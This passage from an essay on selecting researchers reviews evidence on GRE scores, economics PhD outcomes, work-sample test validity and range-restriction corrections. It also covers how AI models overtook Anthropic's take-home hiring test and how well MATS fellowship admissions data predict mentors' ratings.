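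Miller and colleagues were particularly worried about cut-offs. About a quarter of physics programmes advertised a minimum physics score of around 700, which more than half of test takers miss. Women were 20% of the American test takers but only 11% of those above 700. If scores barely predict who will finish, such a cut-off greatly lowers coverage and hardly improves the hit rate.

In *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019), the physicist Michael Weissman objects to the statistics. He points out that students who do well on the quantitative test also tend to do well on the physics test, with a correlation of 0.55 in this sample. Putting both scores in the same model divides their effect between them and makes each estimate uncertain. He compares this to predicting people's height from the sizes of their left and right shoes. The model can't separate the effects of the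 two sizes, so neither may look significant, although shoe size clearly predicts height.

Weissman used the published figures to combine the two tests into one score. The score's effect on whether students finished was about 4.5 times its standard error, and a ratio of two is usually enough to rule out chance. Among American students, the effect was slightly larger than that of undergraduate grades. If 60% of students finish on average, an effect of this size means that about 51% of those at the 10th percentile of the combined score finish, compared with 68% at the 90th.

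His other main objection is to the adjustment for programme rank. Students with poor scores who get into top programmes usually have other strengths, such as research experience, so comparing students within the same tier introduces collider bias and hides part of the effect of test scores. The adjustment also narrows the range of scores.

The adjustment would be correct if top programmes simply make it easier for any student to finish. Students in the top tier had about twice the odds of finishing, but the data can't show how much of that difference came from the programmes and how much from the students. The objection about overlapping tests holds either way. In the physics data, test scores do predict completion, though only modestly, and Weissman agrees that none of the predictors is very powerful.

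A programme that ignores test scores when admitting students avoids much of the problem. Weissman cites a 1993 study of one such psychology programme, where GRE scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.70 with performance in statistics, assessment and research methods courses. A biomedical programme at Vanderbilt University for students from underrepresented groups also admitted people without looking at their scores, which ranged from the 1st percentile to the 91st. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, found no association between these students' scores and their success in the doctorate. The two results are compatible if the GRE predicts performance in courses much better than performance in research. A programme at one university is also unlikely to have enough students to rule out a weak effect.

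In *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017) found that GRE scores did not predict how many first-author papers students in Vanderbilt's main biomedical programme published or whether they won fellowships. The programme was highly selective, and *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* objects that its students had already been screened for the reasoning skills the GRE measures, so the result cannot be extended to applicants with poor scores. The result is still relevant to a funder that chooses only among students at leading departments, because nearly all of its applicants will have passed the same screen.

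### First-year grades in economics

Economics departments have some of the best records of what happens to doctoral students after admission. In *What Does Performance in Graduate School Predict?*, Athey, Katz and colleagues (2007) collected data on 1,029 students who entered the doctoral programmes at Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Chicago in the 1990s. They took the same core courses in microeconomics (the behaviour of people and firms) and macroeconomics (whole economies) in their first year. About 20% of all entrants got their first job at a top-20 department.

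First-year grades predicted who got top-20 jobs. A student who ranked 20 percentile points higher in both subjects was 9.5 percentage points more likely to get one. On that estimate, a student at the 90th percentile in both would have a nearly 40% chance, about twice the average.

The admissions committees' rankings were much worse predictors. At the three universities that supplied them, a student ranked 30 places higher got first-year grades about 7 percentile points higher and was 4.5 percentage points more likely to finish the doctorate. But the ranking did not predict the first job, even when Athey and colleagues used it as the only predictor. They therefore question awarding fellowships by admissions rank.

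Range restriction probably explains part of this failure. Krueger and Wu (1998), in *Forecasting Successful Economics Graduate Students*, studied applicants to graduate school and found that GRE scores, the identity of the reference writers and the committee's ratings all predicted job placement. A committee may be able to tell strong applicants from weak ones and still be unable to rank the few it admits. However, a high rating also helps an applicant get into a leading department, which may itself lead to a better job.

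First-year grades have a similar weakness as evidence. Athey and colleagues suggest that good grades may give students confidence or make a good first impression on professors, who later write the letters that employers read. A first job is also not a direct measure of research, although top departments hire people for the research they expect them to produce.

Grades, test scores, background and admissions rank together explained only about 6% of the variation in the rank of students' first jobs, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.25. Athey and colleagues conclude that economics has no "easily recognizable star profile".

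### How little most economics graduates publish

Most graduates of leading economics departments do little research that economists notice, even though admission is itself an impressive sign of ability. MIT's economics department admitted only 27 of 895 applicants in 2024.

In *The Research Productivity of New PhDs in Economics*, Conley and Onder (2014) followed people who earned doctorates in North America between 1986 and 2000. Their unit of output was one paper in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, so a paper in a lesser journal counted as a fraction of a unit. Six years after graduating, the median graduate of the top ten departments had produced less than 0.03 units. The median was below 0.1 at each of the top five departments and zero at most of them, according to a passage quoted in *Surprisingly high non-success?* (2014).

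Publication output fell steeply with a graduate's rank in the class. Conley and Onder, quoted in *Research Productivity of Economics PhDs*, estimate that only the top 10–20% of a typical class build a record that might earn tenure at a mid-level research university. Lower-ranked departments also produce stars, though less often. The class ranking is based on what graduates later published, so a funder couldn't have used it to choose among students.

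*Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2025) gives newer and less bleak figures for about 8,000 graduates of economics and related programmes at eight elite universities. Fewer than 60% ever published in one of 137 much-cited journals, and about 30% in one of the top six. These figures are compatible with the older ones, because one paper in a middling journal counts as a success in the newer data but adds very little to the older measure.

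These graduates nevertheless wrote about half of the articles in the top six journals in 2020. As a predictor of publishing at least one top paper, a doctorate from one of the eight universities therefore had a hit rate of about 30% and coverage of about half, counting articles rather than people. Both figures are high compared with those for childhood tests, but one paper in a top journal is much easier to achieve than a career at the top of the field.

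Angrist and Diederichs found that admissions became more selective over the 35 years of their data, but graduates' output hardly changed. When a programme grew, its graduates' total output grew in proportion. If committees could rank applicants accurately near the cut-off, the extra students should have been weaker and average output should have fallen. It did not, which is consistent with the finding that admissions rank does not predict job placement.

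A student's choice of supervisor is more informative. Students whose supervisors publish a lot tend to publish more themselves. However, students' output did not clearly rise at universities that employed more such supervisors, so much of the link is probably due to successful supervisors attracting promising students. A funder could still use a supervisor's record to help identify promising students, because the student and supervisor chose each other with more information than the admissions committee had.

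### Early publications

Publications are the first direct evidence of research ability. Angrist and Diederichs found that most economics graduates who establish themselves as researchers do so within six years of the doctorate. By then, between 38% and 58% of graduates had published in one of the 137 journals, depending on the university.

If about half of graduates have published by the sixth year and about 60% eventually do, then only about one in five of those with no paper at six years will ever publish. A funder that rejected everyone without a paper at that stage would lose about one in six of the people who eventually publish.

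The same data are weaker evidence about who will become a leading researcher, because they show when people first publish but not how well the number of early papers, or the citations to them, predicts the importance of later work.

Early publication also affects a researcher's later opportunities. Many universities decide on tenure in about the seventh year, based largely on the papers a researcher has published by then. Those who are denied tenure often lose the time and colleagues they need for research, so some late developers probably stop publishing because they published too little early on. If a funder supported them, early papers might predict later success less well than they do now.

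### The gain over childhood tests

SMPY data let us compare doctoral students with gifted children on the same criterion, which is whether they had tenure at a major research university by about age 50.

| Group | Everyone | Men only |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 on a test at about 12 | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 on a test at about 12 | 10.8% | 10.3% |
| Doctoral students at top-15 departments | 11.3% | 14.4% |

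A doctoral place at a leading department is about three times as good a marker as a score in the top 1 in 100 at age 12, but only slightly better than a score in the top 1 in 10,000. Comparing the figures for men is fairer, because the most selective group of children was mostly male while the doctoral group was half female. The doctoral students' true advantage is probably somewhat larger, because McCabe and colleagues counted everyone they could not find as a failure, whereas the children's figures include only those who answered a survey.

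The larger gain is in coverage, because nearly all professors have been doctoral students, but very few were among the top 1 in 10,000 children. In economics, people trained at eight universities wrote half the articles in the leading journals.

Within a leading department, another general test does little to improve predictions about students. First-year grades help more, since the best students in the core courses are about twice as likely as the average student to get a top job. No comparable figure exists for the chance of doing exceptional research.

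## Work-sample tests in ordinary hiring

First-year course grades predict an economist's first job better than the admissions ranking does, but they exist only for people who have already spent a year in a doctoral programme. A work-sample test takes a few hours. The applicant does a small part of the job under standard conditions, and an examiner marks the result using a scoring guide that experts in the occupation helped write. A prospective mechanic, for example, might have to repair a series of faulty electric motors. Applicants must already know the trade, so employers mostly use these tests for skilled workers such as welders, machinists and carpenters.

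Nearly all studies of work-sample tests compare scores with supervisors' ratings. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and collect ratings after those hired have worked for a while. In a concurrent study, which is quicker, researchers test people who already have the job and use their current ratings. About 80% of the studies behind the main estimates for hiring methods are concurrent.

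Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, which lowers the correlation between test scores and ratings. Researchers correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the raters' reliability, which is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people. If the reliability is 0.60, a typical figure, an observed correlation of 0.26 becomes about 0.34. The correction accounts for random disagreement but not for biases that supervisors share, such as a preference for confident people.

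### From 0.54 to 0.33

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 hiring methods. Work-sample tests had the highest validity, 0.54, slightly ahead of intelligence tests and structured interviews, both at 0.51. The 0.54 figure came from a 1984 review that did not list the studies it used, so nobody could check them.

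*A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) went back to the original studies and concluded that work-sample tests were less valid than psychologists had thought. It found several faults in the older evidence. An influential early review had counted written tests of job knowledge as work samples. Some studies had compared only the best and worst thirds of workers, and leaving out the middle exaggerates the correlation. If test scores and job performance both follow bell curves, a true correlation of 0.26 would appear as 0.31.

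The worst fault was that the person rating a worker's performance had sometimes also given the test or seen the score. Six results of this kind had an average correlation of 0.69. After excluding all such studies, Roth and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26, or 0.33 after allowing for disagreement between raters.

A drop in validity from 0.54 to 0.33 is large for anyone trying to pick the best people. If test scores and job performance follow bell curves, a validity of 0.54 means that about 35% of applicants in the top tenth on the test will also be in the top tenth on the job. With a validity of 0.33, about 23% will be. Among applicants chosen at random, the figure would be 10%.

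The lower figure may be a slight underestimate. Only one of the results Roth and colleagues collected came from actual job applicants, and they had too little information to correct the others for range restriction.

### Old and new figures for the main methods

In 2022 Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens revised the validity estimates for most common hiring methods. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the revised estimates with those from 1998. The last column of the table gives the validity that each method should exceed in nine out of ten settings.

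| Method | 1998 | 2022 | Exceeded in nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Intelligence test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness test | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
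| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions, based on an analysis of the job, and scores each answer. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting and forms an overall impression. The biographical questionnaires in the table cover an applicant's past, and the answers that best predicted performance among earlier employees count most.

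The four best methods all concern the particular job, while intelligence and personality tests measure general traits. But validity varies widely between settings. Across the middle 80% of them, it runs from 0.18 to 0.66 for structured interviews and from about 0.21 to 0.45 for work samples. Interview questions that a funder writes in an afternoon may not reach the average of 0.42. Biographical questionnaires are the safest choice by the last column, but building one requires records of many earlier employees, which a small funder won't have.

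Combining methods helps more than finding the single best one. Sackett and colleagues estimate that a structured interview, a biographical questionnaire and tests of intelligence, conscientiousness, integrity and judgment at work would together have a validity of 0.61. Dropping the intelligence test would lower this only to 0.56. On the older figures, dropping it would have lowered the combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46, which is why many psychologists used to treat the intelligence test as the main part of selection.

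### How a correction can inflate a validity

The revised figure for intelligence tests is lower mainly because Sackett and colleagues rejected the usual correction for range restriction. (The 0.54 for work samples never included that correction, so its fall has other causes.)

Suppose a firm tests its employees and finds a correlation of 0.25 between their scores and their ratings. Allowing for disagreement between raters raises this to 0.32. The firm wants to know how well the test would work among applicants, whose scores probably vary more. The standard formula is:

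corrected validity = U × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Here r is 0.32, and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. The result depends heavily on U.

| Spread of applicants' scores | U | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|
| Same as employees' | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 6% wider | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| 50% wider | 1.50 | 0.46 |

The old figure for intelligence tests relied on a U of about 1.5. John Hunter calculated it in 1983 from the US Employment Service's studies of its aptitude test. He did not have applicants' scores, so he pooled employees from many jobs and used the spread of the whole pool. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, repeated the calculation on a newer set of studies of the same test, with about 38,000 people in each set. They also reduced the pool's spread by 10%, because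 applicants for one job vary less than workers in general. They estimated that the applicants' spread was only 6% wider than the employees'.

Psychologists had also applied correction factors from predictive studies to concurrent ones, which test people already hired. Suppose a firm hires the top tenth of applicants on an interview, and interview results correlate at 0.5 with scores on a test the firm hasn't used. If it later gives the test to the people it hired, their scores will have 89% of the applicants' spread. If it had hired the top tenth on the test itself, the figure would be 41%. Hiring on the test calls for a large correction, but applying the same correction after hiring on the interview would make the test look much better than it is.

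### The dispute since 2022

*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) objects that a lack of data on range restriction doesn't show that there was none. It says employees' scores typically have only about 70% of the applicants' spread on ability tests, compared with over 90% on personality tests, so leaving both uncorrected is unfair to ability tests. It proposes estimating the applicants' spread from national figures for job applicants, reduced to suit each job.

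Oh and colleagues also cite a 1984 review that found similar correlations in concurrent and predictive studies, which suggests similar range restriction in both. Sackett and colleagues reply that Oh and colleagues quoted only half of the review's sentence. Ability tests had an average correlation of 0.34 in concurrent studies and 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer had ignored the scores, but 0.26 where the employer had used them to hire. This supports Sackett's main point that restriction is more severe when employers use the test itself to choose whom to hire.

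The two sides disagree less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) agree in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that researchers should correct for range restriction when they have the necessary information. A later re-analysis of Hunter's own studies, with the 10% reduction, estimates that the applicants' spread was about 16% wider than the employees'. In the example above, that gives a validity of 0.37, which is closer to Sackett's answer than to Hunter's.

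In *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"* (2025), Bobko, Roth and colleagues proposed different methods for ranking predictors. They objected to comparing corrected figures with uncorrected ones, and to ranking traits such as intelligence against methods such as interviews, which can measure many traits. Sackett, Berry and colleagues replied in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* (2025) that most of these objections are unrelated to their rule of leaving a figure uncorrected when the data needed to correct it are missing.

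The first objection does matter for work samples, because their validity of 0.33 is not corrected for range restriction. But even if applicants' scores were 50% more spread out than employees', as Hunter's method implied for ability tests, the corrected validity would be 0.46. The old figure of 0.54 was too high under any of these assumptions.

Newer data also suggest that intelligence tests predict job performance less well than they once did. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and puts the corrected validity at 0.22. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, examined 649 correlations from four periods and found a steep fall in validity. At the extremes, ability explained 42.3% of the variation in job performance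 in the older corrected figures (a correlation of about 0.65) but 2.6% in recent ones (about 0.16).

Steel and Fariborzi attribute the fall to education. Employers now ask for degrees, so the applicants for any one job are more alike in ability than they used to be. People applying for research grants have usually been through even more selection, so a funder should expect a general intelligence test to be of little help in choosing between them.

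### From ordinary jobs to research

Performance varies far less in ordinary jobs than in research. Schmidt and Hunter report that the standard deviation of output is about 19% of the average in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs, 32% in skilled jobs and 48% in professional and managerial jobs. If professional and managerial output followed a bell curve, the top tenth of workers would produce about 18% of the total, whereas the top tenth of Polish scientists produced about half of their country's publications.

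This difference affects how much a test is worth. Schmidt and Hunter calculate the gain over random hiring by multiplying the test's validity, the standard deviation of output, and the average score of the people hired, measured in standard deviations above the applicants' average. An employer who hires the top tenth of applicants for a professional job, using a test with a validity of 0.33, gets about 0.33 × 48% × 1.75, or 28% more output per person. If research output varies several times as much, a test with the same validity would produce several times the gain.

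Work-sample tests would probably not have the same validity for identifying exceptional researchers. Their validity is measured by how well test scores agree with supervisors' ratings, which barely separate a very good researcher from one who produces ten times as much. Raters also agree less about complex jobs, where the correlation between two raters is about 0.48, than about simple ones, where it is 0.60. And supervisors can rate an employee within a year, when a researcher's most important project may not have produced anything yet.

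A short test also measures what people can do when they try their hardest. Psychologists call this maximum performance, as opposed to typical performance, which is what people achieve over months of ordinary work. In the 1980s the US Army had soldiers do tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer ticked off each step. Nearly all of them probably made an effort for the length of the test. Research depends much more on typical performance, since it can take years of work on a problem that nobody has asked the researcher to solve.

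Roth and colleagues examined whether work samples predict better in more complex jobs. They sorted jobs into five levels of complexity, with scientists as an example of the highest, and found no clear trend. This is mildly encouraging for a funder, because it gives no sign that the tests fail in demanding jobs. But the ratings in those jobs have the same weaknesses described earlier, so the result is weak evidence about exceptional research.

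A longer trial could measure more of what matters. Schmidt and Hunter give a validity of 0.44 for job tryouts, in which an employer hires people with minimal screening, watches them work for six to eight months and dismisses those who fall short. In 1998 tryouts looked less predictive than short work samples and far more expensive. They now look more predictive, because the figure for work samples has fallen from 0.54 to 0.33. But the 0.44 comes from the same 1984 review as the discredited 0.54, and nobody seems to have revised it. Schmidt and Hunter also warn that supervisors dislike dismissing people and often lower their standards to avoid it.

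### Programming contests at Google

The best-known claim about engineers comes from Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, who said in a talk that winning programming contests had turned out to be a negative factor for performance at Google. According to *Berksons paradox* (2015), he suggested that winners are used to finding a quick solution and moving on. If he was right, a funder should be wary of informatics olympiad medallists, but Agarwal and colleagues found that these medallists were about 11 times as likely to win a scientific prize as alumni of ten leading universities.

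Norvig later withdrew the finding, explaining that the correlation had appeared in a small early data set and vanished when Google gathered more data. But a lack of correlation among Google's employees wouldn't show that contests are useless, because Google had already selected those employees partly for their contest results.

*Berksons paradox* illustrates collider bias with a university that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on both contests and job performance, and admits those whose two scores total at least 150. An applicant who scores 100 on contests needs only 50 on job performance, while one who scores 50 on contests needs 100. If the two scores are unrelated and evenly spread among applicants, their correlation among those admitted is −0.5.

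The example exaggerates because a real employer can't see future job performance. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) simulates hiring when contest skill is slightly helpful. Among the people hired, contest skill still correlated positively with performance when the employer chose the people who really were best, but the correlation turned negative when the employer gave contests too much weight. An employer who has done that should give contests less weight, but shouldn't ignore them or hold them against applicants.

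Google may well have made this mistake. In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, Furrow (2017) recalls getting a Google internship after a single phone interview, with a physics degree, no experience and a good result in Code Jam, Google's own contest. Furrow, who later led Code Jam's engineering team, also says that the study gave everyone who had entered a contest the same label, from world champions to people who had lost a minor regional round. If so, the study could not have shown anything about winners, whatever its sample.

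Another of Norvig's findings has the same explanation. *Interviewing* (2010) reports him saying that one of the best signs of success among Google's hires was the worst possible score from one of their interviewers. Most applicants with such a score presumably never got an offer. Those who did must have impressed someone else a great deal, and the other interviewers' enthusiasm probably explains their success.

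To find out what contests predict, Google would have had to hire some people regardless of their results, as the US Army did with its wartime pilots.

### What AI has done to take-home tests

Many software companies give applicants a take-home test, a work sample they complete on their own computer. This format works only if the applicant is better at the task than any tool that could do it for them. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic twice had to replace such a test because its own models had become too good at it.

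Tristan Hume designed a work-sample test for Anthropic in late 2023 to hire performance engineers, who make AI models run faster on a given chip. Applicants had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and they could use AI, as they would at work. More than 1,000 people have taken some version of the test, and Anthropic has hired dozens of them. In the first batch, one applicant scored far above everyone else. Soon after starting work, he found a way round a software fault that was holding up a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, and Hume says the test gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them.

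These cases show that a work sample can find strong people whose CVs would not have stood out. They don't establish the test's validity, because Hume doesn't report how scores related to performance across everyone hired, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. Its successor, Claude Opus 4, beat almost every human result within the four-hour limit. Hume then made a second version that began where Opus 4 had started to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours. That version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score any applicant had achieved in two hours. That applicant had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

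Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume decided against it, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI at work. Requiring applicants to far outperform Claude working alone was no better, since people spent about half of the two hours understanding the problem. By the time they had a plan, Claude would be far ahead, and their best strategy might be to watch it work.

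The third version uses programming puzzles with a tiny and very unusual set of instructions, so that Claude can't draw on solutions to similar problems. Hume reports that early scores agree well with the quality of applicants' past work. But the puzzles resemble the job much less, and that resemblance was the main reason to expect a work sample to predict performance. Hume explains that engineers now mostly do difficult debugging, system design and checking that systems are correct, which is hard to test objectively in a short time.

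AI also makes it harder to find out whether a test works. If many applicants submit nearly the same AI-written answer, their scores will be nearly equal and can't predict which of them will do well. If the employer keeps changing the test to prevent this, each version will be out of date before there are enough results to judge it. The first version of Anthropic's test lasted little more than a year, which might be long enough to collect some supervisors' ratings but not to see who does important research. Funders and fellowships that use short coding tests, as MATS does, have the same problem.

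Hume noted that people could still beat Claude if they had unlimited time. That favored longer tests, though models have improved a great deal since January 2026. A longer test would also put off good applicants who already have jobs. Hume had shortened the original test partly because applicants were taking weeks to find four free hours.

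## How well one alignment fellowship's admissions data predict performance

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a 12-week fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In its call for summer 2026, MATS offered fellows a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, free housing, and mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organisations. About three-quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months.

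MATS selects from much the same pool of people as a funder of alignment research would. It also tests applicants and later asks mentors to rate the fellows, so it can compare test results with those ratings. Mentors' ratings of fellows are closer to a measure of research performance than supervisors' ratings of, for example, welders.

The results appeared in MATS (2026), an unsigned public set of 31 short analyses dated 10 May 2026. No signed account of the same data seems to exist. The written conclusions sometimes contradict the tables next to them, and in those cases the tables are more reliable.

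### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

MATS accepted about a third of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. In summer 2026 it made offers to 5.7%. The stages come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
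| Got a work test, an interview or other attention from mentors | 519 | 24% |
| Made at least one mentor's list | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short. It then marked the remaining applications against written criteria, and MATS combined the marks into a composite score. Most of the applicants who reached the mentors did so because of this score. They applied to particular streams (mentors or small groups of mentors who choose fellows together), and each stream ranked the applicants it wanted. The 63 people who were ranked but got no offer went on a waiting list.

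About three-quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, which mostly involves experiments on AI models. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives its formula:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

MATS counts the research mark in full if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they chose. It multiplies the mark by 0.85 if the experience is in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it is in a distant one.

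An applicant might score 3 out of 4 for research in a neighbouring area, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software, 4 for mathematics and 2 for soft skills. The research mark is then reduced to 2.55 and technical execution comes to 2.7, so the composite is 2.52. Empirical applicants who reached the mentors averaged a composite of 2.46.

MATS chose these weights by judgment. In *Are the composite weights right?*, it fitted new weights to the mentors' choices, which raised the AUC for predicting those choices from 0.67 to 0.71. Some of that small gain is luck, because MATS fitted and tested the weights on the same people. Giving all five marks equal weight worked as well as MATS's formula.

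### Predicting whom mentors choose

Among all 1,683 empirical applicants, the composite score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting who would make a mentor's list. Among the 791 who reached the mentors, its AUC was 0.68. The first figure is partly circular, because applicants the score screened out had almost no chance of making a list. The second is affected by range restriction, because most low scorers had already been screened out.

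Neither figure shows that the composite predicts research performance. MATS wrote its analyses before the summer fellows had started, so it had no ratings of them. A mentor's choice and the composite may also be wrong in the same way, for example if both put too much weight on a well-written CV.

In *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, 19%, 7%, 30% and 2% of people in the lowest four tenths made a mentor's list. These are MATS's own figures, and they contradict its claim that almost nobody below about the 30th to 40th percentile of those who now reach the mentors makes a list. MATS uses that claim to recommend rejecting everyone below that level. A cut-off at the 40th percentile would have removed about 33 of the 130 people in that sample whom mentors wanted, or a quarter of them. The rates vary so erratically that the score seems to rank people in the wrong order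 at the low end. Perhaps some of these applicants impressed mentors in other tracks, such as theory, which the empirical formula doesn't measure well.

One formula also has to work for mentors who want different things. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how each mark affected the chance of making a list in interpretability (studying how a model works internally), control and oversight (finding ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it can't be trusted) and capability evaluations (testing whether models can do dangerous things). In the table, a figure of 2 means a mark one standard deviation higher doubled the odds of making a list.

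| Mark | Interpretability | Control and oversight | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Each column covers at most 60 successful applicants, so the smaller differences could be chance. The figures also exclude Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs a separate selection process. But mathematics mattered most to interpretability mentors, and it makes up only 7% of the composite, so a strong mathematician with little engineering experience could fall below the cut-off before any of those mentors saw the application.

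Individual streams differed even more. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the composite with each stream's order of preference and finds correlations from −0.60 to 0.88, with a median of 0.20. Most of this spread is probably noise, because each stream ranked only 5 to 24 people.

### The coding test

After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS decided to screen more applicants for software engineering. In the three intakes before summer 2026 (MATS 7 to 9), applicants took the same standard test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with whether they were admitted and how mentors later rated them.

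| Intake | Applicants with a score | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

The coding test predicted admission fairly well, but fellows with higher scores got no better ratings during the fellowship than the others. MATS calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

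The coding test predicted admission at least partly because reviewers in those intakes could see the scores and used them. MATS also gave anyone caught cheating a score of zero, which raises the AUC if reviewers then rejected those people.

### Whether the coding test is useless

The second half is weaker evidence against the test than it looks, because only fellows have ratings. Applicants with poor coding scores needed other strengths to get in, such as a good research record. This selection can hide the benefits of coding skill among fellows, a problem known as collider bias.

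A rough model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that MATS forms an overall impression of each applicant and admits the top tenth. Suppose also that this impression, the coding score and later performance all follow bell curves, and that the impression has a correlation of 0.45 with the coding score and 0.5 with later performance. The coding score would then predict admission with an AUC of about 0.74, close to the real figures.

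| Validity of the coding test among all applicants | Correlation among fellows |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 |

A test with a validity of 0.2 would thus look worthless among the fellows. The three real intakes combined give a correlation of about −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14. This is compatible with a validity of 0.1 or 0.2 among applicants but counts against 0.3 or more, even after allowing for disagreement between raters. The test is therefore probably worse than the average work sample in ordinary hiring, which has a validity of 0.33. If MATS's overall impressions are less accurate than assumed in the model, there is less bias to correct and the test looks even worse.

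The ratings on particular qualities fit this explanation. Mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The coding score's correlations with commitment in the three intakes were −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14, which combined are too strong to be chance. We should expect a negative correlation if good programmers could get in with less interest in AI safety than other people needed. The coding score's correlations with research execution, the quality a coding test should predict best, were −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04. Those are close to zero, so the link with commitment does not fully explain the test's failure.

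In summer 2026, MATS sent 14 people to the mentors because their coding scores were in the top 10%, although their composite scores had not got them through. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that five of them made a mentor's list, while none of the 14 lowest scorers among those who had advanced in the normal way did. It concludes that the coding test added clear value. But the low scorers had an average composite of 0.06, against 2.55 for the strong coders, so doing better than them is weak evidence for the test. Among all empirical applicants who reached the mentors, 19% made a list. Five out of 14 is a higher rate, but at a 19% rate a group of 14 would do at least as well by luck about one time in ten.

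Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a stream that gives applicants a five-hour take-home test in research engineering. They designed the test without reference to MATS's criteria, so it provides a more independent check. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* covers the 87 people who completed it. Their results correlated at 0.15 with the coding score and 0.05 with the composite, though either true correlation could be zero or as high as about 0.3. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so the correlations would probably be higher among ordinary applicants. Even so, such a weak correlation between two engineering tests is surprising.

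A funder choosing among people who have already passed a process like this one should give the coding score almost no weight. The data provide much less evidence about using the test to screen out people who can barely program, because few of them are likely to have become fellows and received ratings.

MATS kept using coding tests. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by a successful applicant for autumn 2026, describes a 90-minute test in which applicants wrote evaluations for language model output and could use an AI assistant. The applicant scored 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom of the range, but got a place in a stream run by OpenAI's safety team after rejections from eight other streams. The applicant thought an essay proposing a research project had led to the interview. This is one case, but it shows how someone with a weak test score and other strengths can become a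 fellow.

### Predicting ratings from the whole application

In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS combined the coding score with applicants' education, skills and, in intakes 8 and 9, scores from central reviewers. Together these explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in intake 7, 34% in intake 8 and 26% in intake 9. MATS concludes that selecting people from applications is fundamentally hard.

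These percentages are too high, because MATS fitted a separate formula to each intake and tested it on the same people. The formulas for intakes 8 and 9 used nine predictors for only 67 and 55 fellows. Nine columns of random numbers would have explained about 14% and 17% of the variation. The standard correction reduces the 34% to about 23% and the 26% to about 12%. The 8% in intake 7 could easily be due to chance.

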